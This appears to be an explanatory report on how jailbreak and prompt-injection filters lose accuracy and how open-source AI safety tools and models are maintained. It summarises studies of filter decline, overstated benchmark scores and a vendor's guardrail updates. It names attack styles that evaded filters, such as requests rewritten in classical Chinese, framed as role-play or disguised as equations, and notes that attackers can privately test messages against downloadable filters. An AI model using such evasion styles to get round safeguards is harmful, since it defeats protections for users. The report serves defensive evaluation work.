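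The method was less reliable with fewer human labels, fewer retraining messages or a smaller model. When people labelled only the first week, the self-trained detector missed 2.5 per cent of attacks at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, compared with 2.0 per cent for a detector that was never retrained. Retraining on only the half of the messages about which the detector was least certain also gave slightly worse results than not retraining. TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, missed 5.4 per cent with self-training and 0.3 per cent with human labels at the same false-alarm rate. A project that can run only a small model may therefore need more human labelling.

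Self-training also fails on wholly new attacks. The detector labels any attack it misses as harmless, and the next version trains on that mistake. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of computer-generated attack that look quite unlike the human-written templates. Of the prompts that drew a harmful answer from the chatbot, it caught 14 per cent of one kind and 10 per cent of the other.

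To find such attacks, the researchers built a second system that tests what a prompt does. When the chatbot gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected template from the request inside it, puts ten other harmful requests into the template, and counts the types of harm in the answers. If there are five or more, the template is probably a universal jailbreak. The system caught 79 and 51 per cent of the same new attacks. But it acts only after the chatbot has given a harmful answer, and its false-alarm rate was 1 per cent, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts.

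A filter can quickly learn to stop a new attack once someone has labelled examples of it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Meta's LlamaGuard stopped as few as 12 per cent of jailbreaks of kinds it had not been trained on. The paper's own filter learned to stop all the new attacks after a median of two updates, and LlamaGuard took twice as long under the same retraining.

The slow decline that Piet and colleagues measured may not apply to today's filters. Their data are three years old and cover only attacks that fit in a single message. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it, although attackers can test messages in private on any filter they can download.

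### Why test scores flatter a filter

Ordinary tests often miss a filter's decline, so a company that wants to know when to retrain needs tests that reveal it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious. The study's classifiers use the numbers that a language model computes while processing a prompt to classify it. In an ordinary test, the developer shuffles all the prompts, trains on most of them and tests on the rest, so every dataset contributes to both parts. Fomin instead trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

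The score in both tests was the probability that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. With one Llama model, the classifier scored 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training, which means it ranked about 4 pairs in 1,000 wrongly in the first test and 88 in 1,000 in the second. Across four language models, the ordinary test overstated the score by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

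A likely reason is that each dataset has a recognisable style. For example, the collection of emails from the energy company Enron contains only benign messages, and several attack collections contain only malicious ones. A classifier can score well by learning that anything resembling an Enron email is safe, but this won't help it recognise a malicious email. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6 per cent of the time. But dataset style doesn't fully explain the gap, which also appeared in datasets that mix both kinds of prompt, and removing the most suspicious features barely changed the results. None of seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources closed the gap.

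Fomin works for Zenity, a security company with an interest in showing that existing defences are weak, but the code is public and other researchers can repeat the test. The results don't show how fast a filter loses accuracy over time, because an unfamiliar dataset isn't necessarily a newer one. They do suggest that 5.5 per cent may be too optimistic for a filter facing attacks from other sources, because Piet and colleagues drew their later attacks from the same sources as the training data.

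Finished guardrails show the same problem. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guardrails. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it judged 91.0 per cent of prompts from public collections correctly and only 33.8 per cent of newly written ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had been in its training data. There were only 145 new prompts, however, and they may also have been harder, because many presented a harmful request as business or research.

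IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 points on the new prompts, but it sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it, which accuracy scores alone would not show.

A low score can mislead too. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from Protect AI, the company that stopped maintaining LLM Guard and its models, scored perfectly on a test that overlaps with public data and zero on an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar test contains plain harmful requests, but the detector is meant to find prompt injections, so the zero is weak evidence that it is out of date, although the paper treats the score as a failure to recognise newer attacks. Fomin's result is more worrying, because what appears to be the same detector caught only 8 per cent of injections hidden in material such as emails and documents.

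### Six updates to a commercial guardrail

A more recent record comes from Sangfor, which put the original version of its guardrail into service on 30 March 2026. Ming and colleagues followed the product through six updates over about three months, each aimed at a threat that the guardrail had missed.

Sangfor's security team learned of new jailbreak techniques from customers, its own attack exercises, research papers and security forums. Most reports of new harmful topics came from customers. The system also searches for topics that nobody has reported. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the message's average distance from the ten most similar messages in the training data. It sets a message aside if this distance is greater than it is for 99 per cent of the training messages. If at least 30 of these messages form a group, a person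 decides whether they represent a new kind of harm or a harmless change in what customers discuss.

After someone confirms a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For gambling, a harmful example is a question about which staking system is best for a dice game, and a harmless one is a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. The system drops many examples the current guardrail already handles well, then trains a new guardrail on the rest and on data kept from earlier rounds.

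Ming and colleagues score each version with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a filter catches most harmful messages and most of what it blocks is harmful. The system releases an update if the update scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The table compares each version with the one before it. The last column gives the largest fall on any of six general safety tests.

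| Update | New threat | F1 before | F1 after | Largest fall on a general test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | False claims about which country owns a territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | Harmful requests framed as role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 1.4 |
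| 6 | Requests disguised as equations | 68.7 | 97.0 | 1.1 |

The losses on general tests were mostly temporary. The final version scored higher than the original on five of the six tests and only 0.2 points lower on the sixth.

Each update mainly fixed the fault it targeted. The score on requests disguised as equations rose from 58.0 to 68.7 over the first five updates, then jumped to 97.0 when Sangfor trained the filter specifically for them. Keeping a filter current therefore seems to require separate work for each new threat, even when it receives frequent updates for other reasons.

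Retraining also reduced false alarms. The original guardrail caught nearly all the harmful role-play messages in the test but blocked 67 per cent of the harmless ones. In a separate experiment, training for role-play lowered that share to 1.7 per cent.

A typical update took 16 hours, or 24 with an extra round of training, and needed about two hours of staff time. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats over the whole period. The exception was an attack in a language that has little training data and that the language models writing the examples handle poorly. Sangfor's staff took over after two failed attempts. Automatic updating can be corrupted, which is one reason Ming and colleagues still require a person to confirm each threat.

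These results come from the vendor, Sangfor. Two of the authors work there, and the lead author did the research as an intern. The low starting scores probably exaggerate how far the guardrail had declined, because the team built its tests largely from messages the guardrail had got wrong. The high final scores have the weakness Fomin describes, because the test messages came from the same customer traffic as the examples used for each update.

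Ming and colleagues partly answer this objection by recreating three published attacks. The final version of the guardrail scored between 92 and 97 on them. These tests contain only harmful messages, so they don't measure how many harmless ones the guardrail would block.

### What an open project would need

To keep a filter current in this way, an open-source project would need fresh traffic, reliable labels, computing power and a way to release new versions.

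Computing power is probably the easiest to get. Piet and colleagues trained their detector on a single high-end graphics processor. Sangfor used eight for about six hours per update, and renting them for that long would probably cost a few hundred dollars. The cost grows as training data accumulate. Training only on the latest threat would cost less, but the filter might get worse at detecting earlier ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes training a separate small expert model for each new threat and leaving the existing experts unchanged, so that only the component that directs messages to them needs updating. That could suit volunteers, because one group could add an expert without retraining anybody else's.

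SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter that many mail servers use, originally published its detection rules together with its program code. According to Apache SpamAssassin, new rules reached users too late and lost effectiveness too quickly, so a developer wrote a tool that delivers rules separately. A guardrail project could publish new model weights the same way, without making users install a new version of the whole program.

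Labelling takes more work, but perhaps not too much for volunteers. Apache SpamAssassin's *Cleaning a Mail Corpus* is stricter than self-training, since it requires the recipient of each email to check its label by hand and forbids relying on a spam filter's verdict alone. In JailbreaksOverTime, self-training worked well after people had labelled one month of data, or about 2,400 messages at the dataset's average rate. A few volunteers could label that many in a week or two. They would also have an advantage over Sangfor's system if they spoke languages in which the big models write poor examples. But they would have to label more data whenever a new kind of attack or harm appeared.

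A community is most likely to lack fresh traffic. *sharetrawl*, an open collection of chatbot conversations that its maintainers update weekly, was set up because public datasets lag live traffic by six to twelve months and often leave out harmful answers. In September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations, all of which users had chosen to make public. A bank's customers rarely publish their conversations with its chatbot, so such a collection will contain few of those conversations.

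One way round this is to rely on published attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source filter that needs no private traffic or retraining. Every week or month, the filter searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers, stores the prompts and summaries of the methods, and compares incoming messages with them. In a test with an older chatbot model, it flagged 93.9 per cent of jailbreaks, against 72.0 per cent for Meta's Llama Guard 4. Its false-alarm rate was also higher, at 1.6 per cent compared with 0.1 per cent, so the detection rates are not directly comparable.

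The filter is slow and fairly expensive because it makes several requests to a hosted language model for each message. Checking a harmless message and the chatbot's reply takes about ten seconds and costs $0.009, or $900 a day for the bank's 100,000 daily messages. The filter's detection rate fell to 87.8 per cent when the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the filter could weaken if its hosted model were retired, even if its library of attacks were up to date.

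New harms in ordinary-looking messages, such as the gambling requests a bank reported to Sangfor, will also be hard to find in public sources. The bank can't simply publish its customers' messages.

SpamAssassin's volunteers partly solved the same privacy problem. Apache SpamAssassin's *Nightly Mass-Check Runs* explains that they run the latest rules on their own email every night and upload only a log of which rules matched. Banks could similarly test a new guardrail on their own traffic and report only the number of misses and false alarms. This would show whether an update worked, but it would provide no text for training the next version. This method also depends on enough people taking part. In 2011, *Issue #2* of a newsletter for SpamAssassin users appealed for volunteers because the filter's scores were based on the email of only 12 people. The project particularly needed legitimate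 email from people who were not technical or did not write in English.

Sangfor's method could let organizations share information about new threats without sharing traffic, since each update began with a description and as few as 30 examples. A bank employee could write 30 similar messages without customer details and send them to an open project. Somebody at the bank would still have to notice the problem and get permission to describe it to outsiders, including competitors.

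## How long open-source safety projects stay active

A bank's examples help an open project only while someone is still working on the code. Two groups of researchers have measured how long that work lasts, one for robustness test tools and the other for fairness test tools. Neither set out to study guardrails, which probably need more frequent upkeep than test tools.

### Twenty-eight robustness tools

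Owotogbe and colleagues started with 11 robustness tools that an earlier review had compared. They took 43 search terms from those tools' documentation and code, and searched GitHub for each term twice, once among projects and once inside code. They kept at most ten results from each search, which gave 334 new candidates. After reading the project pages, they rejected 317, including tutorials, duplicates and scripts that only reproduced a single paper. The other 17 brought the total to 28.

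The researchers classed a tool as active if its main code had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Of the 28 tools, five were active, 22 were inactive, and Microsoft had archived the other, PromptBench.

This rule is easy to repeat, but it groups very different projects together as inactive. Based on the last-commit years the researchers list, 12 of the 22 inactive tools had gone at least two years without a change. Another six last changed in 2025, before the 180-day window opened in late July. If the window had opened at the start of 2025, 11 tools would have counted as active instead of five.

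A single commit is enough for a tool to count as active, so the active tools also differ in how much upkeep they get. The largest is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which has the backing of a company and a foundation. In 2021 developers proposed 340 changes to ART on GitHub, 44 of which were still open in January 2026. In 2024 they proposed only 108, and 48 of those were still open. ART's maintainers took an average of 173 days to close a reported issue, while the average for each of the other four active tools was below 52 days. ART receives far more reports, but the delay still affects users waiting for a repair.

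### Estimating a lifespan when some tools are still active

Counting the active tools on a single day doesn't show how long tools last. Averaging their lifespans doesn't work well either, because some tools are still active. A tool that began two years ago and is still active will last at least two years, but nobody knows how much longer. Leaving such tools out of the average, or treating them as if they stopped today, makes lifespans look too short.

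The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, accounts for tools that are still active by including each tool only up to its last observed age. Suppose that three of five tools stopped, at the ages of one, three and four years, and the other two are still active, at the ages of two and six.

1. At age one, all five tools are under observation and one stops. The estimated share still active is 4/5, or 80 per cent.
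2. At age two, one active tool leaves the calculation, because nobody has seen it at any greater age. It hasn't stopped, so the estimate stays at 80 per cent.
3. At age three, one of the three remaining tools stops. The estimate falls to 80 × 2/3, or about 53 per cent.
4. At age four, one of the last two stops, and the estimate falls to 53 × 1/2, or about 27 per cent.

The median lifespan is the age at which the estimate first reaches 50 per cent or less, which here is four years. Ignoring the two active tools would have given a median of three. In general, the share still active at age *t* is

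S(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ),

where the product covers every age up to *t* at which a tool stopped, *n*ᵢ is the number of tools under observation just before that age, and *d*ᵢ is the number that stopped then.

Owotogbe and colleagues applied this method to 27 of their tools, leaving out PromptBench because its owner had archived it. They counted a tool as inactive from 180 days after its last commit. The estimated median time a tool stayed active was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. The share still active was 92.44 per cent after one year and 30.42 per cent after five.

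The estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest because they are based on only 27 tools. The one-year figure equals 26/27 × 24/25, which is the result if only two tools stopped in their first year and one young, active tool left the calculation between those two stops. Few tools were observed for more than five years, so the researchers advise caution about the later estimates.

The paper also contains a second, lower set of results, with a median of 2.89 years and 85.7 per cent of tools active after one year, 46.8 per cent after three and 25.5 per cent after five. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the lower results were probably calculated as if each tool stopped on the day of its last commit. That would make them the better guide to how long people worked on the tools.

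Both sets of estimates may be too optimistic. The project search ranked results by stars, so it was unlikely to include tools that were abandoned before anyone noticed them. Leaving out PromptBench, which received its first commit in 2023 and its last in 2024, also raises the estimates slightly. The method ignores long pauses too, so Microsoft's Counterfit counts as active from 2021 into 2025 despite having only 64 commits in that time.

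### Popularity, sponsors and upkeep

CleverHans, the most popular of the 28 tools, received its last commit in 2023, but GitHub users gave it 288 stars in 2024 and 221 in 2025. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, recorded 1,707 downloads in a month but no commits in the preceding year. In the project's description, the maintainers still call the library "under continual development" and say they test it with Python 3.6, which stopped receiving security fixes in 2021.

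Among the ten tools with the most stars, only ART was active. The other four active tools had fewer than 250 stars each. Newer tools have had less time both to collect stars and to lose their developers, so this doesn't mean that popularity harms a project. But a bank that picked a robustness tool by its stars would probably have picked an inactive one.

The type of organization that created a tool is also a weak guide to whether it stays active. In the researchers' list, two of the seven company tools were active, compared with three of the 20 university tools. Percentages elsewhere in the paper imply five company tools and 22 academic ones, so the classification is uncertain.

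Even if the list is right, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the five active tools were picked at random from the 27, at least two would be company tools about 39 per cent of the time. If Intel's developers had not updated LLMart, one of the two active company tools, during those 180 days, the company share would have been one in seven, slightly below the academic share. Two of the three active academic tools come from the same laboratory, so they are hardly independent evidence about universities.

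Companies seem to keep fairness tools more active. Mim and colleagues found the highest and most consistent activity in projects from industry and other non-academic organisations. Developers merged 637 changes into Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox in 2022. Demand may also matter. Activity on LangTest, a tool from the company John Snow Labs for testing language models, surged in 2023 and 2024, when interest in such models was growing quickly.

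### The fairness tools

Mim and colleagues collected fairness tools in much the same way as Owotogbe and colleagues, who borrowed parts of their method. Mim's team searched GitHub for keywords taken from known tools and examined the first ten results for each. To decide which tools were active, they trained a classifier on 1,003 projects that earlier researchers had labelled. The classifier uses 12 measurements from the previous two years, such as the number of contributors and the longest gap between commits. It rated 32.2 per cent of the tools as active and 62.7 per cent as inactive. Owners had archived the other 5.1 per cent.

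The active share of the fairness tools is almost twice that of the robustness tools, but the two shares were measured differently. A classifier that uses two years of activity can count more projects as active than a rule based on the last 180 days. With a window of just over a year, 39 per cent of the robustness tools would have counted as active, a higher share than for the fairness tools.

The best-known result from the fairness study is that 53 per cent of projects became inactive within their first three years. The paper's summary gives this figure without a calculation. Mim and colleagues measured the time between each project's first and last commits and did not use a survival estimate. Many of the active projects were only one to three years old, so they had not yet had three full years in which to become inactive. If the total includes these projects, the 53 per cent figure is too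 low.

The paper also gives different totals for the tools it covers, with 50 in the summary, 61 in most of the text and 62 in one passage. The percentages for active, inactive and archived tools fit a total of 59 instead. A statistical comparison in the paper uses 20 active and 36 inactive tools, which with three archived ones also makes 59, but would put the active share at 33.9 per cent. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall finding, but they are a good reason to read "53 per cent" as "about half".

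The robustness study supports that reading. In its lower set of results, the share of tools that stopped within three years is also 53 per cent.

### How safety tools compare with other software

It's fairly normal for half of all open-source projects to be abandoned within three years. In *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem*, Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues (2025) examined 403,048 libraries in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages. They counted a library as abandoned if its developers had released nothing in the two years before September 2024. Among libraries created between 2015 and 2021, about a quarter had their last release within a year of the first. Of those created up to 2020, between 51 and 59 per cent were abandoned within three years.

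Scientific software appears to last much longer. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) used language models to identify 18,247 scientific projects in a huge archive of public code. It counted a project as abandoned after six months without a commit, almost the same rule as in the robustness study. The projects stayed active for an average of 6.44 years, counting only the first 15 years of each project.

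| Projects | Which ones the researchers included | What counted as stopping | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness tools | 27 tools from an earlier review and GitHub searches | No commit for 180 days | 53% stopped within three years, going by the last commit |
| Fairness tools | About 60 tools from an earlier list and GitHub searches | A classifier's verdict | 53% inactive within three years |
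| Maven libraries | 403,048 libraries with at least two releases | No release for two years | 51–59% abandoned within three years |
| Scientific software | 18,247 projects with more than 300 commits and at least three authors | No commit for six months | Active for 6.4 years on average |

Much of the apparent advantage of scientific software comes from the entry requirements. A project needed 300 commits, three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity, so one dropped after ten weeks was excluded. Only 11 of the 28 robustness tools would meet the requirements for commits and authors.

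Lifespan also varies widely by type of software. Software that serves as shared infrastructure for several sciences lasted 7.44 years on average, while code for a particular publication lasted 3.94. Many robustness tools are probably closer to publication code, since 20 of the 28 have an associated research paper. One of them, DEEPSEC, received five commits in 2019 and none afterwards.

For a fairer comparison, Malviya Thakur and colleagues matched the scientific projects with 36,494 others of similar size and age. At any given age, the scientific projects were about 8 per cent less likely to be abandoned, a much smaller difference than the one in the table. Projects with core developers from American universities had about an 8 per cent higher risk of abandonment than comparable projects without them, which fits the pattern of academics moving on once they have published. Having core developers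 from government was associated with a 14 per cent lower risk.

Abandonment rates depend heavily on which projects a study includes. According to Hasan and colleagues, an earlier study of npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, found that only 15 per cent of widely used packages were abandoned within six years, while Maven lost a larger share in a single year. The npm study looked only at packages that already had many users, whereas Hasan and colleagues included nearly every Maven library with at least two releases. Maven's rate would presumably be even higher if they had included libraries with only one release.

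The length of the cutoff matters just as much. In *Beyond the Grave*, Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) returned to the scientific projects and tried different cutoffs on the 18,030 with usable dates. All of them counted as abandoned after one month without a commit, and 8,010 did after 36 months. The original six-month rule had given about 11,600.

A short cutoff classes many temporarily inactive projects as abandoned. By August 2023, 12,570 of the scientific projects had met the six-month definition of abandonment, but 2,984 of them, or 24 per cent, later showed new activity. In a sample of 750 of these revived projects, only 28 per cent recovered for good, while 32 per cent recovered and then declined again. In another 11.5 per cent, the new activity consisted of automated changes or five or fewer commits in a short period. If the sample were typical, about 7 per cent of all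 the projects classed as abandoned would have returned to lasting activity, but the sample heavily overrepresented popular projects.

A longer cutoff makes fewer mistakes of this kind but delays the warning. Hasan and colleagues defend their two-year rule by pointing out that only 6.6 per cent of Maven libraries ever had a gap of more than two years between releases. But that is a share of all the libraries, including the more than 40 per cent that never went two years without a release. Among those that did, the same data imply that 11 to 13 per cent later published another release. Two years without a release is still a strong sign that a library is finished or abandoned, but a weaker one than the 6.6 per cent suggests.

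*MALTA* (2026) gives each project a score between 0 and 1 instead of using a single cutoff. The score is based on the project's activity in an 18-month period and the 24 months before it. Even a low score is not a definitive sign of abandonment, according to the paper. For someone choosing a safety tool, a score that falls gradually would probably be more useful than a label that changes after 180 days.

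### Finished or obsolete

None of these measures distinguishes a project that has failed from one that has no work left to do. Outskirts Labs' *Open Source Vital Signs*, a small developer's policy for its own projects, explains that its stable projects rarely gain features "because they do what they set out to do". The developer still promises to fix bugs and security problems in them. The repostatus.org scheme for labelling projects makes a similar distinction, and its page *Lifecycle* separates whether software is usable from whether anyone supports it. Under the scheme's definitions, reproduced on GitHub, an "inactive" project is stable and its developers will repair it when they have time, while an "unsupported" project's developers have stopped work altogether. Both kinds can go a year without a commit, so the bank would only find out which one it had when it reported a fault.

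Some evidence suggests that projects often go quiet because they have reached a goal. For *Beyond the Grave*, 75 students read the commit messages, discussions and documentation of the 750 sampled projects to find out why work had paused. Of the 308 projects for which they could identify a cause, 156 had reached a milestone such as a stable release, 91 had lost a maintainer and 29 had completed the research they were written for. The students could not determine the cause for more than half of the paused projects.

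This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers sampled only projects that seemed to have resumed after going inactive. A project that was finished and never needed another commit could not appear in the sample, and the 156 that stopped at a milestone were all changed later. Across the whole sample, the most common identifiable reason for resuming work was a technical or compatibility problem, such as a change in a dependency. Even a complete program can therefore need its developer to return when the software around it changes.

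Owotogbe and colleagues found plenty of maintenance work in the robustness tools. They searched reported issues and proposed changes for words connected with maintenance. Of the matches, 320 mentioned programming interfaces and 104 mentioned deprecation, the announcement that a feature will be removed. A hand check of 120 matches found that 118 were about maintenance. Because the search targeted maintenance, the counts can't show what share of all the work it made up. Developers took a median of about five days to deal with the interface items, but a few took long enough to raise the average to 54 days.

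There is a good argument for leaving a test tool's code unchanged, as long as it still runs, because results stay comparable. The CleverHans developers tell researchers who compare their results with an earlier paper to use the same version as that paper. If a model's score then falls from 80 to 70 per cent between two tests, the researcher can rule out an improved attack as the cause.

CleverHans was meant to serve as a fixed benchmark, but its developers also invite contributions of "the latest attacks and defenses". Nobody had added one to the main code since 2023, so the library is incomplete by the developers' own aims. It is complete enough for a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment from 2021, but not for a company that wants to know whether its new model is safe.

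An old attack tool can still expose weaknesses. If a 2023 attack fools the company's new image classifier, the classifier has a real weakness. The tool's age matters only if the classifier withstands the attack, because a newer attack might still fool it.

### Which tools can stand still

Tools that perform a fixed calculation are the safest to leave unchanged. A lender that compares a credit model's error rates for men and women counts mistakes and divides, and the arithmetic will be the same in ten years. The code around it may still stop working when a new version of Python or a data library comes out. The lender can put this off by saving the tool in a container, a package that holds a program and the exact versions of the software it needs. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording these software versions, the date and the tool's maintenance status for any safety test that a company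 may later have to justify.

Some fairness tools may need more upkeep. A tool that measures bias in a chatbot's answers may rely on a list of prompts, and if the list is public, models can learn it in training, just as guardrails seem to have learned public attack prompts. The calculation would then still be correct, but the score would become less and less meaningful. Somebody would have to write new prompts, even if the code stayed the same.

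A tool frozen in a container keeps its security flaws. The risk is fairly small on a test computer that has no internet connection and runs the company's own models. It is larger if people use the tool to test model files from strangers, which may have been tampered with. A safety component that handles messages from the public lacks the protection of isolation, because attackers can reach it directly.

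Of all open-source safety projects, guardrails are the least suited to going without updates. A filter that has to recognise jailbreaks or new kinds of harm needs regular updates because its task keeps changing, though a guardrail with simple, fixed rules, such as a check for valid credit card numbers in a chatbot's answers, might work for years with only occasional repairs. The date of the last commit may not show whether a filter is current, because developers sometimes publish new model weights on a different site from the code. But if neither the code nor the weights have changed for 180 days, the filter is probably well out of date. Sangfor's commercial guardrail received six updates in about three months, a pace that would mean around a dozen in 180 days.

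## Whether fixes reach the systems that need them

If a bank installs a guardrail and never updates it, a dozen updates released over the next 180 days will not make the bank any safer. The same is true of fixes to the software the guardrail runs on.

PyTorch, for example, had a critical flaw in its function for loading model files, which could run code hidden by an attacker in a file of weights, even when developers loaded the file in a way they had thought was safe. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* that the flaw affects versions up to 2.5.1 and that people who work with language models often load files made by others. A filter that still runs on PyTorch 2.5.1 is exposed, however well PyTorch's developers maintain later versions.

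### Vulnerable packages in 52 language-model projects

Liu and colleagues examined how maintainers of the GitHub projects behind 52 open-source language models handle flaws in third-party packages. They read the code to identify the Python packages each project uses, then looked them up in a database run by the security company Snyk. Together, the projects used 482 packages, which had 890 known vulnerabilities.

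Many projects have a file that lists their dependencies and the acceptable versions of each. An entry can specify one exact version or a range, such as "4.28 or later". Liu and colleagues checked 33 projects with such a file and found that 25 (76 per cent) allowed at least one version with a known flaw. StarCoder, a model that writes code, required exact versions of two packages, and both versions were vulnerable.

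The 76 per cent figure probably overstates the danger, because the researchers counted a range as vulnerable if any version in it had a flaw. Someone who installs the project today will usually get the newest version the range allows. Exact versions are a better test, and about 20 per cent of those had a known flaw. Even then, a project may never use the faulty part of the package.

To see what maintainers did about such flaws, the researchers searched the projects' histories for words such as "security" and "vulnerability" and found 914 accepted changes. Two researchers read them all and agreed that 100 dealt with real vulnerabilities. Those 100 came from only nine of the 52 projects. Most were small, with four in five consisting of one deletion and one addition, and 79 moved a dependency to a newer version.

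Half of the version updates came within 11 days of the release of a safe version, and the slowest took 502 days. The 11-day median is considerably shorter than the 39 days Kim found developers took to replace a retired model after its shutdown, but it covers only the updates that somebody made. If two projects out of ten update after 11 days and the other eight never do, the median is still 11 days. The number of fixes also rose almost in line with a project's number of stars, so the median mostly describes a few popular projects.

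The maintainers of the other 43 projects were not all negligent. Some may have updated a package without mentioning security, which a keyword search would miss, and some of the projects may be code from old papers that is no longer used. But a bank that copies the dependency list from one of these unused projects will still get outdated packages.

Maintainers most often fixed "out-of-bounds" flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, with 17 version updates. Flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, flaws that let in untrusted code, and cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages, accounted for nine each. Few updates fixed denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker crash or stall a program, although these were by far the most common type of known vulnerability, at 262 of 890.

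Liu and colleagues conclude that maintainers give priority to the most dangerous flaws. That is plausible, but the counts measure how often maintainers fixed each type of flaw, not the order in which they fixed them. The known flaws are also concentrated in TensorFlow, which accounted for 200 of the 239 disclosed in 2021. A project that runs on PyTorch doesn't need fixes for any of those.

### How often anyone updates a published model

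Developers share most open-weights models through Hugging Face, which keeps a history of changes, or commits, to each model, much as GitHub does for code. The first large study of that history, *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023), collected data on more than 380,000 models in November 2023 and found that 71 per cent had fewer than five commits. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, which suggests that many developers make a few commits in one sitting and then leave the model alone.

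A long commit history doesn't prove that anyone is maintaining a model. Some training programs save the weights to Hugging Face after every training step, and each save counts as a commit. One entry had 97,237 commits. Castaño and colleagues warn that such automatic commits give "an illusion of high maintenance".

They also used a clustering algorithm to sort the models into two groups, based on measures such as the number of commits, the gaps between them and the number of authors. It put 16.4 per cent in a high-maintenance group and 83.5 per cent in a low-maintenance one. The true share of well-maintained models is probably below 16.4 per cent, because automatic commits can put a neglected model in the high-maintenance group. Only about 2.5 per cent of the 2.76 million commits were purely corrections, and those included fixes to typing errors in the documentation.

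Three commits on one afternoon in 2023 may be all a translation model needs, but they are a bad sign for a jailbreak filter.

When an author does change a model, users may not notice. Software developers commonly number their releases so that a move from 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 means a small repair and a move to 3.0.0 means other programs may need changes. Hugging Face has no such rule. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models and found that only 6.64 per cent had a version number in their names. Users could learn little from the numbers that did appear, because the kinds of change behind a "v2" did not differ significantly from those behind a "v1.1".

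Owners changed the files that hold the models' weights 524,419 times, 41 per cent of all the file changes in the study. Ajibode and colleagues treat these changes as potential new versions, almost all of them unannounced. This overstates the number of real versions, because it includes the automatic saves that Castaño and colleagues describe. Still, a user can't tell from a model's name whether its weights have changed since last month.

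A program that downloads a guardrail by name each time it starts may get different weights from one start to the next, with a different rate of false alarms and no notice of the change. Owners can prevent this by attaching a tag such as "v1.0" to one state of the model, so that users who request the tag always get the same files. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,200 such releases and found that they tended to bundle significant updates, particularly to documentation. A bank that requests a tagged version avoids unannounced changes, but it won't receive repairs until somebody changes the tag in its settings.

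### Why a corrected base model leaves its copies unchanged

The 52,227 models in Ajibode and colleagues' study came from 299 base models, an average of about 175 per base. A fault in a popular base model can therefore turn up in hundreds of others, and fixing the base model does not remove the fault from them.

Ordinary software is easier to repair than a fine-tuned model because a program normally refers to a library by name and can fetch the new version when the library's developers publish a fix. A fine-tuned model usually contains its own altered copy of the base model's numbers, with no link back to the original.

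Suppose one of those numbers is 0.50 in the base model, and fine-tuning changes it to 0.53. The base model's developer later finds a fault, retrains the model and publishes a version in which the number is 0.41. The fine-tuned model still has 0.53. Its owner could add the old adjustment of 0.03 to the new number, and do the same for all the others, but fine-tuning produced those adjustments for the old weights, so the owner would have to test whether the result works.

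Redoing the fine-tuning on the corrected base model is more dependable, but it requires the original training data. Sangfor could do this with its Qwen3 guardrail, because it keeps data from earlier rounds. Outsiders often couldn't do it for an abandoned model, since only 15.6 per cent of the releases that Ajibode and colleagues studied included any information about their training data.

Quantised copies of a model, which store its numbers less precisely to save memory, are simpler to replace because anyone can quantise the corrected model without training data. But somebody has to do so and publish the result, and then everyone who uses the old copy has to switch.

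It can also be hard to tell which models still have a fault inherited from their base model, because fine-tuning may have weakened it or made it worse. A security team can search for a vulnerable version of PyTorch by its version number, but to find an inherited fault, it has to know where each model came from and then test each one.

### Old components in commercial software

Companies with paid developers also run a lot of old code. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) covers 947 commercial codebases that Black Duck audited between November 2024 and October 2025. Of these, 93 per cent contained at least one open-source component with no development for two years or more.

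Black Duck sells these audits and the software for managing such risks, so it benefits when the problem looks large. The codebases are also not a random sample, because companies submit them for particular reasons, such as a planned takeover or a regulator's requirements.

The 93 per cent figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because the average application contained 1,180 open-source components. If each component independently had a 0.23 per cent chance of being inactive, about 93 per cent of applications that size would contain at least one inactive component. Some inactive components will be small, finished programs that need no further work.

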